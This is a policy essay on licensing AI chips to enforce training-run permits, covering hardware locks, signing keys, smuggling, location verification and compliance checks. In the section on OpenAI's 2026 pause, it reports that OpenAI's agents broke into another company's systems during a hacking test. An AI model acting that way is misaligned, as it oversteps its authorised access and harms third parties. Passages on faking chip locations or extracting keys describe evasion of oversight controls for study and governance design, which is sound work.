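Petrie suggests that if a law couldn't compel the update, the US government could make it a condition of keeping favorable treatment for future chip exports, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty.

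Access to new chips would probably be the strongest of these incentives for a large cloud company. At current growth, more than 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so a company that couldn't buy chips would soon fall behind. A mandate could apply the same condition at home by forbidding sales to anyone whose existing chips hadn't passed attestation. An owner with a few thousand old chips and no plans to buy more would have much less to lose. If the five large American owners updated all their chips and nobody else did, about 15 million H100-equivalents would remain unlocked at the end of 2026, enough for more than 500 covered runs at once.

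An owner who refuses to add a lock still has a working chip, so the law has to set rules for such chips. It could bar them from covered runs, require regular inspections, and allow their sale only to approved buyers. Some owners would have good reasons to refuse, for instance if the manufacturer no longer wrote firmware for an old model or the update crashed their software. The same restrictions would let these owners keep using their chips without being treated as cheats.

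### Registration, approved sites and buyback

These restrictions only work if the authority knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter an international control system when countries join and declare them. Sales records can help check these declarations. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch traced 15.7 million to a named company and another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

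Finding the buildings is harder. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer willing to wait that long could complete a covered run at a site near the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

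A stricter option is to confine unlocked chips to approved sites. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips into monitored facilities, in one of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Inspectors would measure the chips' power use and network traffic from outside, which might work even for chips with no security features. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they would have those chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Complying would be easiest for the large cloud companies, whose chips are already in big data centers. A small company might have to move its chips or pay somebody to host them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether such measures are technically feasible, not whether the cost would be acceptable.

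The government could also buy unlocked chips and destroy them. In the largest smuggling case, servers worth $2.5 billion held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, buying the 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by miscellaneous owners would cost about $60 billion, though used chips should be cheaper. However, Epoch estimates that black-market prices are up to 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. A buyback at second-hand prices would attract universities and small firms that wanted to replace old equipment, but owners willing to sell to smugglers could get far more.

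### A cutoff date for covered runs

The cheapest rule would leave unlocked chips in service but ban covered runs on them after a set date. Owners could still use them for small training jobs and for inference, which took up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

It would have a drawback, however. By Li's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times, so the latest chips have improved much more at inference than at arithmetic. Owners might therefore prefer to serve customers on the new chips and train on the old ones, which is the opposite of what the rule would require.

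The requirement could take effect long before the old chips wear out. If the existing stock were 53 million H100-equivalents and growing 2.6-fold a year, the first three months of sales after a complete switch to lockable chips would add 27%, or 14 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for almost 500 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with a gradual switch, developers would probably have enough lockable chips within a year. The law would need a provision for runs already under way, perhaps allowing them to finish under inspection. It should also discourage companies from stockpiling unlocked chips before the deadline, for example by applying an earlier date to chips bought after the law passed.

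### Smuggled and second-hand chips

None of these incentives would influence an owner who bought chips illegally, has no warranty and will never apply for a permit. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and perhaps a third of China's.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in cases from indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the amount each was likely to sell, and got about 700,000. The two results are close, but both rely on some of the same press reports. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%.

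Two cases account for most of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting the $2.5 billion in servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Many of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may not have gone to China. But C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, says its own count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low because it covers only six months of government records.

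Together, 660,000 H100s could carry out about 23 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. But many of the smuggled chips are scattered. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000, which would take four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if they were H100s. The large schemes are more worrying, because the Supermicro servers alone would be enough for almost five covered runs if they went to one buyer.

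Locks on new chips would make future smuggling less profitable, but they would also make old chips more attractive to anyone who wanted to train without a permit. The supply would come from legal owners replacing their equipment. If chips lasted five years, about 32 million unlocked H100-equivalents would go out of service in the fifth year after the switch to lockable chips. If 2% of them reached the black market, that would match Epoch's estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025. A registry would therefore have to track each unlocked chip until its owner proved its destruction, and resale rules would need to be in force before the first lockable chips went on sale.

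## How licenses would be granted, renewed and withdrawn

A lockable chip keeps working only while somebody signs licenses for it. For a covered run, the authority would have to decide whether to allow the run and, if it did, keep signing licenses for months. Petrie says little about how it should decide, but proposals for regulating frontier AI describe much of the procedure.

### What a developer would submit

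Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* suggests the lightest version, in which anyone with a large number of chips would register training runs in advance. The developer would describe the model it planned to train, its safety measures, the previous model's test results and the tests it intended to run on the new one. The data center could file its own account as a check. Petrie's application for chip licenses covers the hardware instead, listing the chips' identity numbers, and can also include the owner, purpose and location. The authority would need both kinds of information to match the run it approves with the chips it unlocks.

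Registration only informs the regulator. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how it could grow into a permit system. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As risks rose, regulators could ask for a risk assessment, such as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually a run might need approval in advance, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do. If the developer couldn't convince the regulator that the risks were low enough, the run wouldn't go ahead.

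Belfield thinks that sharing a risk assessment would be a small burden, since developers already plan expensive runs carefully and consider the risks. That seems right, but waiting for approval could cost much more. At $2 per chip-hour, a 40,000-chip cluster left idle for a month would waste about $58 million of computing. A developer could avoid most of this loss by applying while its chips were still busy with other licensed work, provided the law set a deadline for the authority to decide.

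### What the authority could judge in advance

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares AI permits with the work of three US agencies: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The paper similarly separates controls on training a model, releasing its weights and giving customers access through an online interface. A training permit would cover only training, so a finished model might still need approval before anyone outside the company could use it. The paper concludes that such licensing would be constitutional in the United States, though no court has ruled on a training permit because no law requires one.

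The authority can't test a model before it is trained, but it can examine the run's size, the data, the security of the weights, the developer's record and results from smaller models. It still can't be sure which capabilities the run will produce, so a sensible permit would approve the run in stages. For the earlier example of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it might allow 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a time and require tests on the partly trained model before each new stage.

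Guarantee processors could enforce these stages with built-in tests. Petrie and colleagues suggest in their interim report that a worrying result should lead to further tests or stronger safety measures. With a simpler lock, the authority could withhold the next licenses until it had the test results. The permit could also limit the run to named sites and require the developer to isolate it from outside networks, report incidents and admit inspectors.

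### Who should decide

Petrie argues that chipmakers probably shouldn't make licensing decisions, because they have a conflict of interest. Refusing a license could bring them bad publicity and would often mean turning down a major customer. But CNAS's January 2024 report allowed either a manufacturer or a regulator to renew licenses. That may be good enough for smuggled chips, where the manufacturer only has to check who the rightful owner is. A training permit, however, requires judging whether a customer's model is too dangerous, and a chipmaker lacks the expertise to do that and has little reason to say no.

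Even so, the manufacturer would keep some control over licensing. A dishonest employee could slip a different public key into an official version of the firmware, and chips that loaded it would accept licenses from someone other than the authority. Taking licensing decisions away from chipmakers deals with their reluctance to refuse customers, but the authority still has to trust the chipmakers' security.

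An export-control agency, such as the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, already licenses chip sales and would gain experience with chip security under the Chip Security Act. But its staff mostly decide who may receive goods, not whether a training run is safe. Its decisions are also part of trade policy. The department's March 2026 draft would have let the largest foreign buyers meet its conditions by investing in American data centers, and training permits could be bargained over in the same way.

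An AI regulator would be better at judging models. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, although Ansari notes that it does so by agreement with developers, without a legal mandate. A regulator would need the power to refuse licenses, and much stronger security if it also held the signing keys. If it answered to a minister, the minister could pressure it.

An independent commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would make that harder, especially if its members had fixed terms and came from different parties. But it would take longer to create and would probably have to recruit many of its experts from the few companies it regulated.

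Dividing the work seems better than giving all of it to one of these bodies. An AI regulator or commission could decide on permits, a separate office could hold the keys and sign only for approved runs, and the export agency could keep records of who owns which chips. An official who wanted to favor or punish a company would then need help from another office.

### From a permit to a working chip

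After granting a permit, the authority creates and signs a license for each listed chip. Petrie proposes that the chipmaker then distribute the signed licenses from its existing servers. The chipmaker can't change a license without invalidating the signature, and the authority doesn't have to deliver licenses to millions of chips itself.

A data center with no outside connection can also take part. Its staff collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the authority, by email in the simplest version, then carry the licenses in on a storage device. A week's licenses for 40,000 chips would fit easily on a memory stick. Nothing about the model has to leave the building, although the authority may also want attestation reports. Designs that need a fresh request for each license are more awkward. If the request and the license each took two days to deliver, the staff would have to send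 the request at least four days before the current license ran out.

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the authority to renew licenses automatically under normal conditions. It could refuse if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner was linked to a banned party or if new export controls applied. CNAS would also allow refusal if a user had declined a legally required check, and Petrie would allow it if inspectors had found a chip missing. These grounds all concern the chip or its owner, and a training mandate would add grounds that concern the run, such as failing a safety test or using more FLOP than the permit allows.

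### Refusals and appeals

If chips are off by default, an authority that doesn't act on an application has the same effect as one that refuses it. The law would therefore need a deadline for each decision, written reasons for a refusal, and a rule for missed deadlines. If the authority is late with a routine renewal and nothing has changed, the developer should get the licenses anyway. A missed deadline shouldn't count as approval for a new covered run, because an overworked office would then be approving applications it hadn't read.

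The law must also specify whether the chips can keep running during an appeal. Suppose the authority stops the 40,000-chip run and the appeal takes 60 days. If the chips stay off, the developer loses about $115 million of computing. If they stay on, the developer completes another 41% of the run, and the appeal may be decided too late to matter.

A developer can save the partly trained model and resume later, so a mistaken stop wastes time and money but needn't destroy the work. That is a reason to keep the chips off during a dispute about a dangerous capability, with a hearing within days. The run should continue if the dispute is about paperwork. The developer might ask to use the idle chips to serve customers, but a lock that counts clock cycles doesn't show whether they are being used for training again, so the authority would have to send inspectors or refuse.

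### How long a license should last

A short license lets the authority stop a run quickly, but it also makes an outage at the authority more disruptive. If the chips' renewal dates are spread evenly, some chips will have just received a license when the authority orders a stop, and others will be about to run out. The stop therefore takes effect after half the license period on average and the whole period at most. The table applies this to the 145-day run, assuming no chip has a spare license.

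| License length | Average time until a chip stops | Longest time | Share of the run the chips could still complete | Chips stopped by the end of a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 0.3% | All |
| 6.8 days | 3.4 days | 6.8 days | 2.3% | 44% |
| 18 days | 9 days | 18 days | 6.2% | 17% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 31% | 3% |

The 6.8 days come from Petrie's example license, the 18 days from the possible shortage of fuses on the chip, and the 90 days from the update interval that Petrie and colleagues suggest for the guarantee processor. At 90 days, a developer could finish almost a third of the run after losing its permit, which is far too much for a rule meant to prevent dangerous training. Daily licenses would allow very little further training, but a weekend failure at the authority could halt the country's largest clusters.

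A license of about a week therefore looks reasonable for covered runs. The run might stall sooner than the table shows, because with 6.8-day licenses about 5,900 of the 40,000 chips would stop on the first day, and the developer would have to reorganize the job around the rest. Owners with too few chips to reach the threshold could have much longer licenses, since stopping their chips quickly matters less.

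A stop would take longer if the developer had spare licenses. With three on every chip, it would take 24 days on average and 27 at most. The authority couldn't cancel the spares, because Petrie's example license has no expiry date and the chip doesn't contact anyone before using it. Attestation before each new batch would limit the number of spares, but honest developers need a few to cover restarts. One spare per chip would raise the average delay to about ten days.

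The security blocks limit hoarding differently, since each license is valid only for the block's latest random number. An owner might still build up a large allowance inside the block by sending several requests in a row, so the authority would have to limit how often it replied.

Emergency delivery by satellite link or courier reduces the need for a large reserve. Developers and the authority would need to rehearse it, because an untested courier service might well take more than three days to organize, which would be too slow to help in a three-day outage.

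### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could sign licenses for every chip that accepts that key. To prevent this, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to steal enough keys, but also makes it more likely that an accident will block a genuine license.

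Suppose there are three holders, each with a 5% chance per year that its key is compromised and a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that these events are independent. If the chip requires two signatures, a forger has to compromise at least two holders, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least two are unavailable, which would block licenses, is the same. If the chip requires all three signatures, the chance of forgery falls to 0.05³, or about 0.01%, but a single absence blocks licenses, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

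| Signatures required | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.009% | 0.2% |

Requiring signatures from four of six key holders is slightly safer against forgery than requiring all three of three, and much less likely to fail, so adding holders can help more than demanding unanimity. But these comparisons assume that the holders are independent. If all three holders in the two-signature arrangement bought the same model of key-storage device, and it had a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that exposed every key, the chance of forgery would rise from 0.7% to about 1.7%. Holders should therefore use different equipment and keep it in different places.

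Petrie would also store the keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key, and use different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys matter most for his security blocks, because nobody can change the key wired into them, whereas a manufacturer could replace a stolen key in the firmware design with an update. A batch would have to contain fewer than 29,000 H100s to keep one stolen key from unlocking enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

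### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's voluntary pause in 2026 raised many of the same questions that a compulsory pause would. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skills, an event now known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the hacking ability that OpenAI classes as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

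OpenAI chose the date, the scope and the conditions for restarting, and the government had no formal part in those decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay to Astra's release.

A compulsory suspension would first need a trigger. OpenAI acted partly on preliminary evidence, and an authority that had to wait for proof would often act too late. But a developer would object to losing millions of dollars a day over a suspicion. The authority could suspend a run on preliminary evidence for a short period, perhaps 14 days, after which it must show stronger evidence or resume signing.

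The scope of a suspension would be harder to settle. When OpenAI paused jobs, it continued smaller-scale training and testing to check its safeguards, reviewed the paused jobs one by one, and moved safety work to the new secure systems first. Petrie's lock would stop this work along with the dangerous run. An authority would have to keep licensing a small part of the cluster, say 2,000 of its 40,000 chips, so the developer could do the research needed to end the suspension.

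Expiring licenses would also stop chips too slowly in an emergency. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A weekly license takes more than three days on average to stop a chip. With 18-day licenses, some chips would still have been running after the two-week pause had ended. Expiring licenses can keep a developer from continuing a run for months against the authority's orders, but they can't interrupt an attack in progress. To interrupt an attack, the permit would have to require the developer to have its own fast shutdown, with the lock as the fallback if the developer didn't use it.

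The authority would also have to decide whether to suspend one company or all of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Suspending one company is enough if the danger comes from its poor security, but if the danger comes from a training method that everyone uses, suspending one developer mainly helps its rivals. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds the same weakness in contracts that let outsiders halt training, because they bind only the companies that sign them. A company facing a costly halt could also withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. The paper therefore concludes that lasting oversight needs laws with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

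### The kill-switch objection

The best-known argument against locks is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. It appeared in August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). So Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

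Reber writes that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He compares a lockable chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, through which the US National Security Agency offered strong encryption but kept a way for the government to read the messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and people lost confidence in systems with built-in government access.

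Part of this objection doesn't apply to licensing, because Reber objects to controls that can disable a chip remotely without the owner's knowledge, whereas license locks would be public and wouldn't receive an "off" command. CNAS says its scheme needs no secret monitoring or backdoors. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) contrasts the Clipper Chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run and helps deter theft. The Enclave shows only that a chip can contain a reliable lock, because it protects the device's owner rather than restricting them as a training lock would.

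Hackers pose a different risk from the one Reber describes. A thief with the signing keys could mainly unlock chips, not switch them off. The firmware design may be an exception, because its chips reject any license numbered lower than the last one they used. If a hacker could forge a license with an enormous number and load it onto a chip, the chip might then reject every genuine license. Limiting how far the number can jump from one license to the next would prevent this.

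To shut down chips everywhere, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the keys, including the backups, or block the signing service for longer than the licenses lasted. Ansari regards the guarantee processor as a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues would keep it as simple as possible and publish its design so that outsiders could look for flaws.

Nvidia also points out that its processors work in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. A training mandate could exempt such equipment, since it needs locks only on data-center chips. But a hospital that rented data-center chips from a cloud company could lose service in a long outage. Longer licenses for chips that do essential work would reduce this risk.

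Political abuse is harder to prevent, because an authority that can stop a dangerous run can also stop a company whose owner has angered the government. Petrie and colleagues reply that data-center locks would be of little use for controlling ordinary political activity, and that a determined government could already sell chips only to licensed cloud companies and make them police their customers. They are right, but a lock would make such control cheaper and faster. They propose legal or even constitutional limits on the rules, and a requirement that several parties sign every change.

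Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers can refuse. If one president can dismiss all three key holders, the requirement protects against thieves but not against the president. Sharing keys with other countries would help more. Requiring more signatures also makes it easier to withhold a license unfairly, since under the three-of-three rule any one holder can stop a company by not signing.

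In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues point out that uniform rules give whoever sets them little power over any particular company, whereas individual licenses can be used to target one. A training permit is an individual decision, so a mandate gives up some of the protection that uniform rules provide. Published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal would restore part of it.

The interim report suggests the most direct safeguard, which is that every chip could permanently keep the right to return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on the size of the cluster it can join. A company that lost its permit could then still serve customers and run small jobs, so withholding a license would no longer disable the chip completely. Petrie's all-or-nothing clock-cycle lock can't offer this. But the right would have to be irrevocable to be worth much, so the authority couldn't lower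 the limit on cluster size. As better algorithms reduced the computation that a dangerous model needed, the permitted clusters would eventually be large enough to train one.

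## How regulators would check compliance

A licensing authority would have to check that declared chips have working locks, that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips, and that a permitted run stays within its terms. Evidence for one may be useless for the others. For example, the authority could confirm that every declared chip has a perfect lock and still miss a warehouse of undeclared ones. It could also have a complete list of the world's chips without knowing whether a company has trained past its limit.

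| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips owners have declared, and where those chips should be | Chips that nobody declared |
| Attestation | That a chip runs approved firmware | Whether somebody has altered its circuits or copied its key |
| Location verification | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Who is using the chip, and for what |
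| Cloud records | How much computing a customer bought from one company | Work on the customer's own chips or at another cloud company |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how many chips a site could be running | Whether the chips are training a model |
| Random inspection | That few of the declared chips have disabled locks | Chips missing from the list |
| Dismantling sample chips | Whether the circuits match the approved design | The state of chips outside the sample |

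### Testing the locks

Checking starts with the registry, because inspectors need a list of chips before they can sample any. Each entry would give a chip's identity number, owner, building and firmware version, and the owner would report every sale, move and breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten would start the record at the factory and follow the chip through testing, packaging and installation. Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that they compare include a registry of chip locations.

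Attestation lets the authority check the firmware of every listed chip without a visit. But a valid report proves only that something holding the chip's private key signed it. An owner who physically altered the circuits to bypass the license check might still be able to send a genuine report. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) warns that someone with physical access might also extract the key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. The paper proposes identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead. In small tests, this method recognized the same chips with up to 100% accuracy.

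Some checks therefore have to happen on site. A test of Petrie's firmware lock could be quick, because restarting a chip wipes its allowance. An inspector would choose a chip, restart it without a new license and try to run a job. If the chip did any work, the lock would have failed.

Regulators can test a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a cluster has 30,000 chips and the owner has disabled the locks on 1% of them. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of having a working lock, so the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips all have working locks is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. Inspecting 300 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one disabled lock. The table gives the sample size needed for the same probability when the owner has disabled more or fewer locks, and how long the chips with disabled locks would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if they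 were H100s.

| Locks disabled, out of 30,000 | Chips to inspect | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (0.1%) | 2,850 | 264 years |
| 300 (1%) | 300 | 26 years |
| 3,000 (10%) | 29 | 2.6 years |
| 7,900 (26%) | 10 | 1 year |

An owner who wanted to finish such a run within a year would have to disable the locks on so many chips that checking a sample of ten would probably reveal the tampering. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a much larger sample, because 300 chips could reach it in just over three months.

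These figures assume that the test always works and that the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will choose. If the test caught only half of the disabled locks, inspecting 300 chips would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors should draw the identity numbers after they arrive and test those chips before the owner can swap them.

A restart test wouldn't find a backdoor added at the factory, since the chip could behave normally until it received a secret command. To find one, a laboratory would have to take chips apart. If somebody had altered 7,900 of the million chips made in a year, the laboratory would need to dismantle about 380 for a 95% chance of getting an altered one. At the $18,000 per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, those chips would cost about $7 million, before laboratory work. A national program could afford that, but repeating it at every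 data center would be too expensive, so it makes sense to dismantle chips from the production line and use the restart test on chips in service.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tests whether a chip is where the registry lists it. A trusted server times the chip's signed reply, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the signal spent at most five milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays.

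Suppose an owner says its chips are in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore times their replies to check. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, would take about 20 milliseconds or more, so a reply in 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Adding servers in other places narrows the area where the chip could be.

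The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location estimates at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to shift the estimate that far. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data center from its neighbor. A well-resourced owner might also fake a location, for instance by leaving a device with the chip's stolen key in the approved country.

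A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or on a network with no outside connection. If 1% of the chips in a 40,000-chip cluster failed to reply on a given day, the authority would have 400 cases to explain, most of them probably innocent. A lock makes this easier because the authority can withhold a chip's next license until it replies. A chip without a lock can keep working without replying, so somebody has to go and look for it.

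Knowing a chip's location is less useful for enforcing a training mandate than for stopping smuggling, because a chip can be in the right building and still be part of an unapproved run. Regulators would mainly use location reports to catch errors in the registry and to enforce permits that limit a run to named sites. Chip owners might also welcome the reports. O'Gara and colleagues point out that accurate ones would let owners show that their chips haven't gone to restricted buyers, which could reduce the burden of export controls.

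### Fleet Intelligence and the dispute over tracking

The closest thing to such a system now in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service the company introduced in 2025 to help customers track their chips. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which draws on The Register, reports that Nvidia gives each data-center chip a digital certificate during manufacture. Software in the data center then collects readings such as the chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them using the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers.

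On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The rule may not cover every foreign neocloud, since CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* refers only to "some" overseas providers. The results are meant for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

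Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The attestation behind the service works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older H100s can't provide the same evidence. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each did the work of two or three H100s, they would be little more than 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents the world had at the end of 2025.

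Fleet Intelligence doesn't lock chips or measure training runs. Its readings could show that a chip is busy, but it isn't designed to work out which chips share a job or how many FLOP the job has used. The requirement also leaves out American companies' data centers in the United States, where most of the largest runs would take place. The Chip Security Act wouldn't fill these gaps. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch.

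Lawmakers, experts and industry have disagreed about whether chips can be tracked. In May 2025, Representative Foster said that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. When Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence that December, it confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association still objected that tracking was unproven and might not be feasible.

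Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

The association and Foster may have meant different things by "feasible". A smuggler might be able to fool software that correctly locates an honest customer's chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software location checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that tracking would impose major costs on trusted American companies. He prefers better vetting of customers, closer supervision of resellers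 and more monitoring of cloud computing.

Nvidia's own requirement has largely settled that basic tracking is possible, but it doesn't show how well tracking would work against an owner determined to evade it. Tracking is also much easier than locking a chip or counting the FLOP in a run, so Nvidia's change of position is only weak evidence that the rest of a mandate is feasible.

### Looking for undeclared chips

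Undeclared chips are probably the hardest part of compliance to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the first task to become impractical as the computation needed for a violation falls. Tracking each new chip from the factory gets more expensive at lower thresholds but still works. Hidden sites become harder to find, because a small site looks like many other buildings and has fewer employees who might talk.

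At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw 29 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect. They would use about 700,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari reports that BLOOM, the open language model mentioned earlier, used about 3,600 a day during training. A developer with 290 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days while drawing only 0.3 megawatts, roughly as much as a large office building, so satellites would be of little use for detecting the site.

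Power monitoring may be more useful at declared sites. If an owner has declared 30,000 H100s, which would draw about 30 megawatts, and the building draws 40 megawatts for weeks, inspectors should ask what is using the other 10. The cause may be inefficient cooling, but it may also be 10,000 undeclared chips.

For smaller sites, the authority would have to rely more on records. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, so the authority could compare their memory deliveries with the number of chips in the registry. Trade and company records can help find chips that disappeared after a sale. C4ADS used them to map how restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including through purchases by universities and an importer that brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. Such investigations are slow and usually find chips long after they have moved. Employees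 may know about a hidden cluster much sooner, which is one reason to reward those who report it.

A finished model can also contain evidence of the chips used to train it. Before training, software fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, and the order of those numbers depends partly on the type of chip. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes a method for finding traces of these numbers in published weights, which the American researcher Will Depue published in November 2026. He reproduced 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights exactly on a Blackwell chip, but not on an H100. He also tested 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and his results matched the named hardware in every case.

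Depue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. That doesn't prove smuggling, since a company could have rented the chips abroad. Under a training mandate, the method might show that a developer had started a new model on an old type of chip without a lock. But it works only if the developer publishes the weights. The traces also come only from the chip that generated the starting weights, so a developer could generate those on one lockable chip and do the rest of the training on thousands of chips without locks.

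### Checking a permitted run

The licenses give the authority only a rough idea of a run's size, because they count clock cycles, not FLOP. The authority also needs some evidence from outside the lock.

Cloud companies already have much of the information regulators would need. For billing and maintenance, they record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 69 million H100-hours to reach, a warning at a quarter of the threshold would come after about 17 million H100-hours.

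This would help detect a developer that splits a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP among four cloud companies. Each company would supply about 35 million H100-hours, which is below the threshold but well past the level that triggers the first warning. The authority could then combine the four warnings if the cloud companies had checked who owned their customers. Otherwise, the developer could open each account under a different company's name. Cloud records also don't cover developers that own their chips.

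Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing work. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Their developers trained them on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster. The classifiers used measurements of the whole cluster, such as power use and network traffic, and of individual machines, such as processor and memory use.

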